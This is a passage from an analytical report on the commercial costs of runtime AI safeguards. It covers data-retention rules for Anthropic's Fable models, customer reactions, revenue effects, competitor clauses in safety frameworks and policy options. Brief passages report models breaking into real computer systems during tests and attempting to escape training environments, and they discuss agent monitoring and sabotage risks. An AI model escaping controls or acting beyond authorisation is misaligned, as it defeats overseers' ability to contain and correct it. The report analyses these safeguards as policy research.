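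AI researchers and developers were angrier about a third safeguard, which limited Fable's capabilities in some cases without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and that the company quickly backed down. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic said hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). So Anthropic could lose customers' trust even over a safeguard that rarely affected legitimate work, if they discovered it for themselves.

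Some large customers supported the retention rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces statements from Anthropic's help page in which the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, endorse the approach.

The best evidence that customers held back comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play the problem down. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, it acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. A business that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Storing the data would cause these problems even if Anthropic's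 reviewers never opened a file.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed the terms

OpenAI made privacy a selling point. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company noted, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and it promised to continue offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies by name.

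Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than two weeks later. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from business customers and notes that it followed OpenAI's move. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue), so it had probably begun the work before OpenAI's announcement.

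Both companies' systems still look for patterns across many requests. They differ from the June rule mainly in who controls the data.

| | Anthropic's rule, June | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, August preview | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data can stay | In storage with 30-day retention | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud account |
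| Who can read flagged content | A small group of Anthropic reviewers | The customer, unless it chooses to share the content | The customer, with no review by Anthropic staff required |
| What the developer learns from an alert | The flagged conversation | The type and severity of the activity | Automated systems detect the pattern and send the alert to the customer |

The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Anthropic's new system still requires customers to store data for its monitors to examine. Anthropic therefore kept most of the safeguard and changed the part that customers disliked. The new system may be weaker in one respect, because a customer's own staff could misjudge an alert or even be the people misusing the model.

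Anthropic also accepted a temporary gap in its protection by promising eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. It still maintained that effective detection requires stored data. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

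Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfers. These charges are probably tiny. A company that processes a billion tokens a day, or roughly 4 gigabytes of text, would accumulate 120 gigabytes in thirty days. Storing that much would cost about $3 a month at 2.5 cents per gigabyte. If a tenth of the tokens were output, the output alone would cost $5,000 a day at Fable 5.1's price. Reading and transferring the data would add something, but these customers clearly weren't objecting to the price of storage.

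### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file in the United States before it first sells stock to the public. On the cover, Anthropic warns investors that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people it affects, which gives them legal room to accept some costs for safety.

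*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that page 49 of the filing discusses Fable's retention problems. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the filing downplays how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI, so it treats falling behind in capability as a threat to the whole business.

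Other warnings concern what could happen if safeguards fail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic described attackers using AI to find software vulnerabilities and write malware, and warned that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

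These warnings don't show that customers left, because companies list risks broadly in an S-1, partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding one. But the discussion of retention shows that Anthropic thought the issue important enough to tell investors about.

Losing customers could be especially expensive for Anthropic because of its large commitments to buy compute. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows. For example, a customer might pay $10 million a year for answers that take $4 million of compute to produce. If the customer leaves and Anthropic can use the chips for equally valuable work, it loses $6 million of profit. If the chips sit idle, it loses the full $10 million. Absorbing a new 20% safety overhead on that customer's queries would cost $0.8 million,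 so one departure could cost as much as absorbing the overhead for 7 to 12 such customers.

### Did the safeguards reduce Anthropic's revenue?

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while OpenAI's grew by almost 50% from a smaller base. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's result disappointing by the company's own standards and mentions Fable's retention rule among the possible reasons. But growth that fast shows that the safeguards did not cause customers to leave in large numbers.

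The effect could still have been considerable. If revenue would have been 5% higher without the objections to Fable, growth would have been 52% instead of 45%. That is more than $800 million of sales in one quarter, yet many other changes could have produced a difference of the same size:

- **Model quality.** Mowshowitz reports that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which were the obvious alternatives for a customer that would not accept retention.
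- **A government order.** On 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July with the retention rule still in force, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026). Some customers may have become wary of relying on a model that could disappear overnight.
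- **Prices.** Anthropic's price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million. Forkast (2026) describes aggressive pricing for AI agents as part of the same strategy as the new privacy terms.
- **Rivals' releases.** OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Mowshowitz considers it impressive.
- **The time of year.** Some observers claim that customers use AI less in the third quarter.

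The September change doesn't provide a clean comparison either, because Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on the same day that it offered zero retention. Any increase in sales could have come from a better model or better privacy terms. Fable was also on the market under the original rule for only about nine weeks (three days in June, then July and August), and large companies may take longer than that to approve any new model.

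Revenue figures also don't reflect some of the change in what customers bought. A bank that rejected Fable could stay with Opus and keep zero data retention. Anthropic would keep the customer but, at the prices Sacra gives for later versions of these models, receive $20 per million output tokens instead of $50. If the bank moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose the full $50.

Anthropic could get a better answer from its billing records, because the June rule affected only customers with zero retention. If, for example, those customers' spending grew by 35% in July and August and other businesses' spending grew by 45%, the 10-point gap would be a first estimate of the rule's effect. Banks and hospitals may always adopt new models more slowly, so Anthropic should subtract the gap it saw after earlier launches. If that gap was usually 4 points, the estimate would fall to 6. If the rule caused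 the remaining gap, it should have narrowed in September, when eligible customers got zero retention back.

### Why customers noticed privacy and refusals but not compute

A business can see a new data rule in its contract, and its engineers can see when a request goes to a weaker model, but its bill doesn't show how much compute the safeguards used. Fable 5 had one price that included the cost of its safeguards, and Anthropic did not sell an unguarded version to the general public for comparison. Anthropic's new privacy options also leave API prices and usage limits unchanged, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

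Refusals can also cost a customer more than a small compute overhead does. A company might pay $5 for each coding task it gives to an agent. If serving compute makes up two-thirds of that price and the developer passes on the full cost of a new safeguard, a 1% overhead adds about 3 cents per task. If the safeguard also sends one task in 100 to a weaker model, and an engineer paid $90 an hour spends 20 minutes fixing the result, each fix costs $30. That averages 30 cents per task, about ten times the cost of the extra compute.

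A 20% overhead would add 67 cents per task, more than twice the cost of the false alarms. So compute can matter more than refusals when the overhead is large and customers pay for it. A customer that left over the price might never know that safeguards had contributed to it.

A developer may be able to reduce false alarms by spending more on compute, for example on a larger second-stage classifier. In the example above, halving the false alarms would save the customer 15 cents per task, which would justify up to about 4.5% of extra overhead even if the customer paid for all of it. Cutting safety compute to the minimum could therefore make a product less attractive.

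### Does safety attract customers?

Companies told Anthropic that they already monitor their staff for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards checks for stolen or leaked passwords and keys, and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The first check helps the customer directly, while the second mostly protects other people. Because both checks use the same stored data, a developer can recover part of the cost of protecting outsiders by selling protection to its customers.

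Several companies publicly welcomed the system. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank had helped shape it because its industry needed such safeguards. Stripe, which had endorsed the June rule, said it would now be able to use Anthropic's most capable models while keeping the logs in its own cloud account. Another customer expected to use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not.

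Anthropic chose these statements, and many of them praise it for removing an obstacle it had created in June. They show that businesses want control over their data, but not that a business would pay more for a model because it refuses to help strangers build weapons. A survey could test this by asking buyers to choose between two equally capable models with different prices and safeguards, though people often claim to value safety more than they do when spending real money.

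Sales figures slightly support the idea that a reputation for safety doesn't drive businesses away. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards. But Anthropic may have won those customers with better coding models, and it had not yet introduced the retention rule.

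A reputation for safety is also hard to separate from a reputation for capability. Anthropic had earlier declared a model called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, which also implied to buyers that it was powerful. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing. If the warnings do attract customers, it may be because people want the most powerful model rather than the safest one.

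Anthropic lost one very large customer, the US government, because it limited how its models could be used. In February, President Trump announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to make lawfulness the only limit on the government's use of its models, which would have allowed mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. The company challenged the designation in court, but a divided panel of judges upheld it in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

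Anthropic's political dispute with the government is the clearest case of an AI developer losing a customer over a safety policy, though it is unlike an ordinary purchase. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the conflict could also lead other customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also reports a warning about lost revenue. Compute played no part in the dispute. The case also shows that a large buyer can use its purchasing rules to penalise a developer for its safety limits, as well as to reward it.

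### When accidents cost the firm money

In Tsoy's model, accidents reduce the profits of the firms that use AI, through fines or damage to their reputation. For example, competing travel agencies might use the same language model to answer customers. If one agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that agency's reputation suffers.

The model has four steps:

1. The provider of the language model decides how much safety training to do.
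2. Each agency negotiates a fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers, as in the earlier Cournot examples.

An agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs.

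To see how competition affects the decision, suppose two agencies each have a cost of 0.40 per sale, and extra safety training would lower it to 0.36. The table gives their profits before subtracting the cost of the training, calculated with Tsoy's formula for a market of 10,000 customers who see the two agencies as fairly close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Who does the extra training | First agency's profit | Second agency's profit |
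|---|---|---|
| Neither | 459 | 459 |
| Only the first | 567 | 419 |
| Both | 522 | 522 |

If the training costs 80, the first agency gains by doing it alone, because its profit before that cost rises by 108. Part of that gain comes from taking business from the second agency, whose profit falls by 40 to 419. The second agency then gains by doing the training too, because its profit rises to 522 before the cost and 442 after it. Both agencies end up with 442, which is 17 less than if neither had done the training. Competition can therefore lead firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

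The provider's incentive is weaker because it has to negotiate with the agencies over the gain from a safer model. If training costs the provider 8 and makes the model worth 10 more to the agencies, the training is worthwhile for the industry. But if the provider can capture only half of that gain through higher fees, it receives 5, so it doesn't do the training.

Tsoy also examines laws that set a minimum level of safety. These laws raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

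The result applies only partly to Fable 5. The main version of the economic model behind it has a single provider, so it doesn't cover customers leaving Anthropic for OpenAI. It also assumes that safety training never makes the language model less useful, whereas Fable's classifiers sometimes interfered with ordinary work. Finally, it treats safety training as a one-time expense that lowers the cost of every later sale. A recurring safeguard lowers that cost only if it saves the firm more on each answer than it costs to run.

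Suppose a filter costs 1 cent per answer and prevents harm worth 4 cents per answer on average. A firm that considers only profit will run the filter if it would otherwise bear more than a quarter of that harm. When an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may sue or leave, so the firm could bear most of the harm. When a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital, the firm may bear very little unless the law makes it liable.

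Even under strict liability, a developer with $130 billion in cash and other assets could pay for at most about a quarter of the harm from an attack that caused $500 billion of damage. Insurance could cover more, but Anthropic's warning suggests that insurers might not be able to cover the largest disasters. The incentive from liability is therefore weakest for the harms that the most important safeguards are meant to prevent.

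### Are customers moving to open-weight models?

Some business customers threaten to move to open-weight models, citing price. A week before Fable 5's release, Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing, and that some open models were just as good "without the price tag". An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. These worries predate the retention rule, so it can't have caused them.

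A company could also switch for privacy. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its data stays there and no outside classifier interferes with its work. But customers who disliked Fable's retention rule could more easily switch to Opus or OpenAI's models, which were available with zero retention. Only customers who also wanted to avoid the filters had a strong reason to choose an open-weight model.

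Total usage of open-weight models doesn't show whether customers switched because of data retention or price, since it counts both kinds of customer together. Comparing groups of customers would be more informative. If banks and hospitals moved to open-weight models in July and August while retailers with similar AI bills did not, retention would be a likely cause. If use rose most among the companies with the largest bills, whatever their industry, price would be the better explanation.

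Safeguards could also push customers towards open-weight models by making guarded models more expensive. Suppose a guarded model costs $10 per million tokens and an open-weight one costs $2. If serving compute accounts for two-thirds of the $10, a 20% safety overhead adds about $1.11 to the price. Removing the safeguards and passing on the whole saving would close only 14% of the $8 gap. With a 1% overhead, it would close less than 1%.

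## Do developers weaken safeguards when rivals spend less, and can common rules help?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept the option to relax some safety commitments if their rivals are less careful. Yet both added safeguards in the summer of 2026 without waiting for a rule that would bind their competitors. A common rule could protect a careful developer's sales, but current rules mostly require disclosure and audits rather than checks on each answer.

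### Anthropic's conditional promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

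Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful one may no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Fortune (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic alone stopped training models.

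The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes promises that depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
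| Every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case most relevant here, where a rival with weak safeguards is level with or ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises don't cover. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

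These conditions mostly apply to delays. Anthropic's plan for recurring safeguards against chemical and biological weapons doesn't depend on what competitors do, and it includes classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers. The plan sets a minimum level of protection, not of compute, so Anthropic can meet it with a compute overhead of about 1% instead of 23.7%.

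Anthropic promises to report on its monitoring of models that might sabotage the organisations using them, but it sets no similar minimum for these models. It does expect to meet its own recommendations for the industry. Its firmest promise therefore covers a safeguard that now costs little, while agent monitoring, which may cost far more, is less protected from competitive pressure.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

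Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its own requirements for a type of risk if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the framework, but was still applying it to Astra on 1 September.

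The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone plan an attack, people blocked by OpenAI's filter can use that model instead, so the filter prevents few attacks. The filter is still worth running if OpenAI's model is more capable or if the rival may soon add its own.

The same reasoning fails for agents that do things nobody authorised. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have an independent 10% chance per year of a serious incident with their agents, and monitoring would lower that to 2%. If neither company monitors, the chance of at least one incident is 19%. If only OpenAI does, the chance is about 12%. OpenAI's monitoring removes about 7 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the 8 points it would remove if the rival did not exist. The rival's failure to monitor its agents is therefore a poor reason for OpenAI to stop monitoring its own.

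The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that OpenAI itself decides whether an adjustment would increase the overall risk. Another is that the requirement to stay ahead of the rival provides little protection if the rival does almost nothing. If the rival's filter stopped 10% of attacks, OpenAI could weaken its own from 95% to 20% and still meet that requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects more broadly that the framework leaves open how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

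### What the companies did in August 2026

That month, OpenAI took on a large recurring compute overhead even though its closest rival appeared to see no need to slow down. This was the opposite of what its competitor clause might suggest. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and expanded the monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the compute it covers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had said days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

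The contrast between the two companies was smaller than it looked, because both slowed down and added recurring checks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. It had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and built classifiers that watch for attempts to escape a test or training environment. In tests, these classifiers block the action and end the task.

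OpenAI had reasons to pause training despite competition. It had committed in its own framework to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level, according to Fortune (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Losing them could have slowed the company more than the two-week training pause did.

The recent incidents may have mattered most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely only when the risk is low, and restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide their AI systems' capabilities. The events of August fit this pattern, but one summer is far too little evidence to confirm it.

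Many people inside the companies still think competition limits what they can do alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports on a letter whose signatories include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one developer from slowing down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits on its pace.

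The letter and most of the August measures concern the speed of development. A developer can return to full speed after a two-week pause, but it pays for monitoring for as long as it runs. Freedman expects market pressure to affect how long OpenAI's efforts last, and a developer has longer to give in to that pressure when the cost recurs.

### The safety tax model

Cheaper compute might seem certain to help, because developers could then afford more safeguards. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show why it could also make a disaster more likely. In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI system:

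1. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety.
2. Its performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute it spends on performance.
3. Its safety is *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the compute it spends on safety. Safety is measured as odds, so *s* = 9 means nine chances in ten of avoiding a disaster.
4. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' performance combined. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

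The constants *A* and *B* set how productive the compute is, and α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with it. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

When compute becomes cheaper, developers buy more of it for both purposes. The extra safety compute makes their systems safer, but the extra performance makes them harder to control. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

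*c*^(α − θβ)

The table shows the effect of a developer doubling both, starting from a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, with α and β each equal to 0.5.

| Safety tax (θ) | Change in the odds | New chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 times as high | 91.5% |
| 1 | None | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.84 times as high | 88.3% |

Cheaper compute therefore improves safety when θ is less than α/β and reduces it when θ is greater. Real developers could also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find each developer's best choice given the other's choice. For identical developers, they found the same threshold. They tested this for many values of the constants but did not prove it.

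Applying the model to safeguards suggests that cheaper compute could help with some risks but not others. The safety tax is probably low for recognising weapons requests and higher for monitoring agents, because the monitor may have to improve as the agent does. But the model is only a rough guide here, because it covers a single race with one prize and leaves out customers and cost per query.

Jensen and colleagues also tested subsidies as a way to help a careful developer with higher costs. A very large subsidy to one developer works, because its rivals can barely compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller one can backfire, because as the careful developer pulls ahead, its rival may move compute from safety to performance to keep up. When one developer was only somewhat more worried about safety than the other, subsidising it often made a disaster more likely.

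Chips used for monitoring can also train models. If a government gives a careful developer free chips for monitoring, the developer may use them, or the money it saves, to train a more powerful model.

### Closing the cost gap

Governments have tried several ways to keep firms that pay for their carbon emissions from losing business. The same methods could reduce a cost gap between AI developers, though some fit AI better than others.

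**A common standard** is the most direct option. It stops rivals from gaining by skipping the safeguard, though it doesn't make the safeguard cheaper. In the earlier Cournot examples, a firm lost far less profit when its rivals also paid for the safeguard.

The standard should set a required result rather than an amount of compute. If a law required every developer to use 10% of its inference compute on safeguards, a developer whose excellent classifier needed only 1% would have to waste the other 9%. A limit on the share of attacks that succeed in independent tests would reward methods that use less compute. However, such tests are expensive, and inspectors would have to repeat them as attackers developed new attacks. Anthropic recommends a version of this approach in which outside bodies judge whether each developer's safety case is strong enough.

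**Rebates tied to output** are another option. Canada uses a similar system for heavy industry, where a factory pays only for emissions above a benchmark set per unit of output. A government could charge AI developers for unguarded inference and return the money to all developers in proportion to how much inference they sell.

Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on inference, and only one runs a safeguard, which costs it another $20 million. The government charges the other developer $20 million and returns $10 million to each, so both have a net cost of $110 million. But the careless developer still has no financial reason to add the safeguard, because doing so would raise its net cost to $120 million. It gets half of its own fee back, so the fee would have to exceed $40 million before adding the safeguard saved it money. This problem would be smaller in an industry with many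 firms, but a few large developers dominate AI. The rebate also rewards developers for selling more inference, and they could inflate their figures with cheap, low-value answers.

**Border charges** make importers pay a cost that domestic producers already bear. The EU has introduced one for the carbon emitted in making goods such as cement and steel. A government could similarly charge foreign AI developers that sell to its residents. Many tax authorities already collect sales tax on foreign digital services.

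Setting the right charge would be harder, because an inspector can't tell from an answer which checks a foreign developer ran on it. A simpler rule would let developers sell access only if their service meets the domestic standard. Neither method helps careful developers when they sell abroad, where they still compete on price with rivals that lack safeguards.

**Shared safety tools** reduce the cost of safeguards. Developers already publish classifiers and designs for probes, and governments could pay for more. Tsoy finds that subsidies, unlike audits and fines, raise profits as well as safety investment, but they need public money. A finished classifier also avoids part of the problem with free chips, because a developer can't use it to train a more powerful model. But attackers can practise against a public classifier, so developers may need private checks as well. A rival that cares only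 about cost still has no reason to run public or private checks.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Once a developer has released a model's weights, a rule that applies only to developers can't control what other people do with the model. But a government can regulate the companies that host it for paying customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to set security requirements for developers, hosts, and businesses that build products on AI models. The proposal concerns cybersecurity, but a standard for runtime safeguards could cover the same companies.

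Enforcement of common rules would miss people who run an open-weight model on their own chips, including some of those most likely to misuse it. It could still protect careful developers' sales, because most business customers buy from companies that a government can identify and fine.

Foreign developers are a problem if they can offer unguarded models at a lower price, but they need chips to do so at scale. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if every American developer used 20% more compute for the same work, the effective advantage would still be 7.5 to 1, so Chinese companies could not take over most of that work. But an American host can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, which is another reason to include hosts in any standard.

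Developers could also agree on a standard among themselves. Anthropic wants an industry-wide mechanism for controlling the pace of development that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". Lawfulness could be an issue because a shared safeguard could raise prices, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious of agreements between rivals that do so. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the leading developers to agree.

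### Rules that raise rivals' costs

A large developer may support a common standard because it hurts competitors. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by enough. The strategy can increase profits immediately, unlike selling at a loss to drive a competitor out of business.

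In the three-firm Cournot example, a firm gains if its rivals' costs rise by more than 1.5 times as much as its own. If a law requires a classifier that adds 1% to one firm's unit cost and 5% to the other two firms' costs, the first firm's profit rises from 225 to 246, while each rival's falls to 199. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests add about 1%, so it might gain from a law that required equally strong protection from every developer.

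That wouldn't show that Anthropic supports regulation for this reason, or that the law is a bad one. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) covers a dispute in which Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, compared the regulation Anthropic's chief executive wants to the DMV, an American driver-licensing office. Kahn replies that many industries do well despite safety regulation.

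Lawmakers can reduce the risk by looking at how a rule affects costs, whatever its supporters' motives. They could require a developer that asks for a standard to license its low-cost method to competitors. They could also limit paperwork and testing for small developers, as Anthropic recommends. These fixed costs are the most likely to protect large firms, as certification did in the cement industry.

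### What current rules require

None of the main laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 sets a minimum amount of safety compute or requires a particular check on every answer.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. If a developer's framework promises to run classifiers on every answer, quietly switching them off could break the law. But the developer chooses what to promise, and can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. A rival that promises less has fewer obligations, so the law could discourage developers from making specific promises about expensive safeguards.

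The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a common standard for runtime safeguards. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which also covers foreign developers that sell in the EU. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to keep severe risks at an acceptable level, using safeguards that can withstand attacks. The code gives filtering of prompts and answers as one example, but companies choose their own methods, so two signatories could comply with very different compute overheads.

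OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. It says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires, so at least part of its safety spending is still voluntary.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could in principle cover monitoring. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is weaker. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the call commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no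 common limits on risk.

Audits and reports do little to close a gap in cost per query. They are mostly fixed costs, which a large developer with no runtime safeguards can easily pay.

Audits would be more useful if they covered how developers use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose this and that independent auditors check the figures. In its illustrative example, serving customers takes 19% of a company's compute and safeguard classifiers take 4%. If the classifiers check only customers' queries, the safety overhead is 4/19, or about 21% of the compute used to serve customers. Regulators could use such figures to compare developers, which they can't do with the percentages that companies publish now. They would also need test results, because a developer could have a 21% overhead and still use classifiers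 that catch very little.
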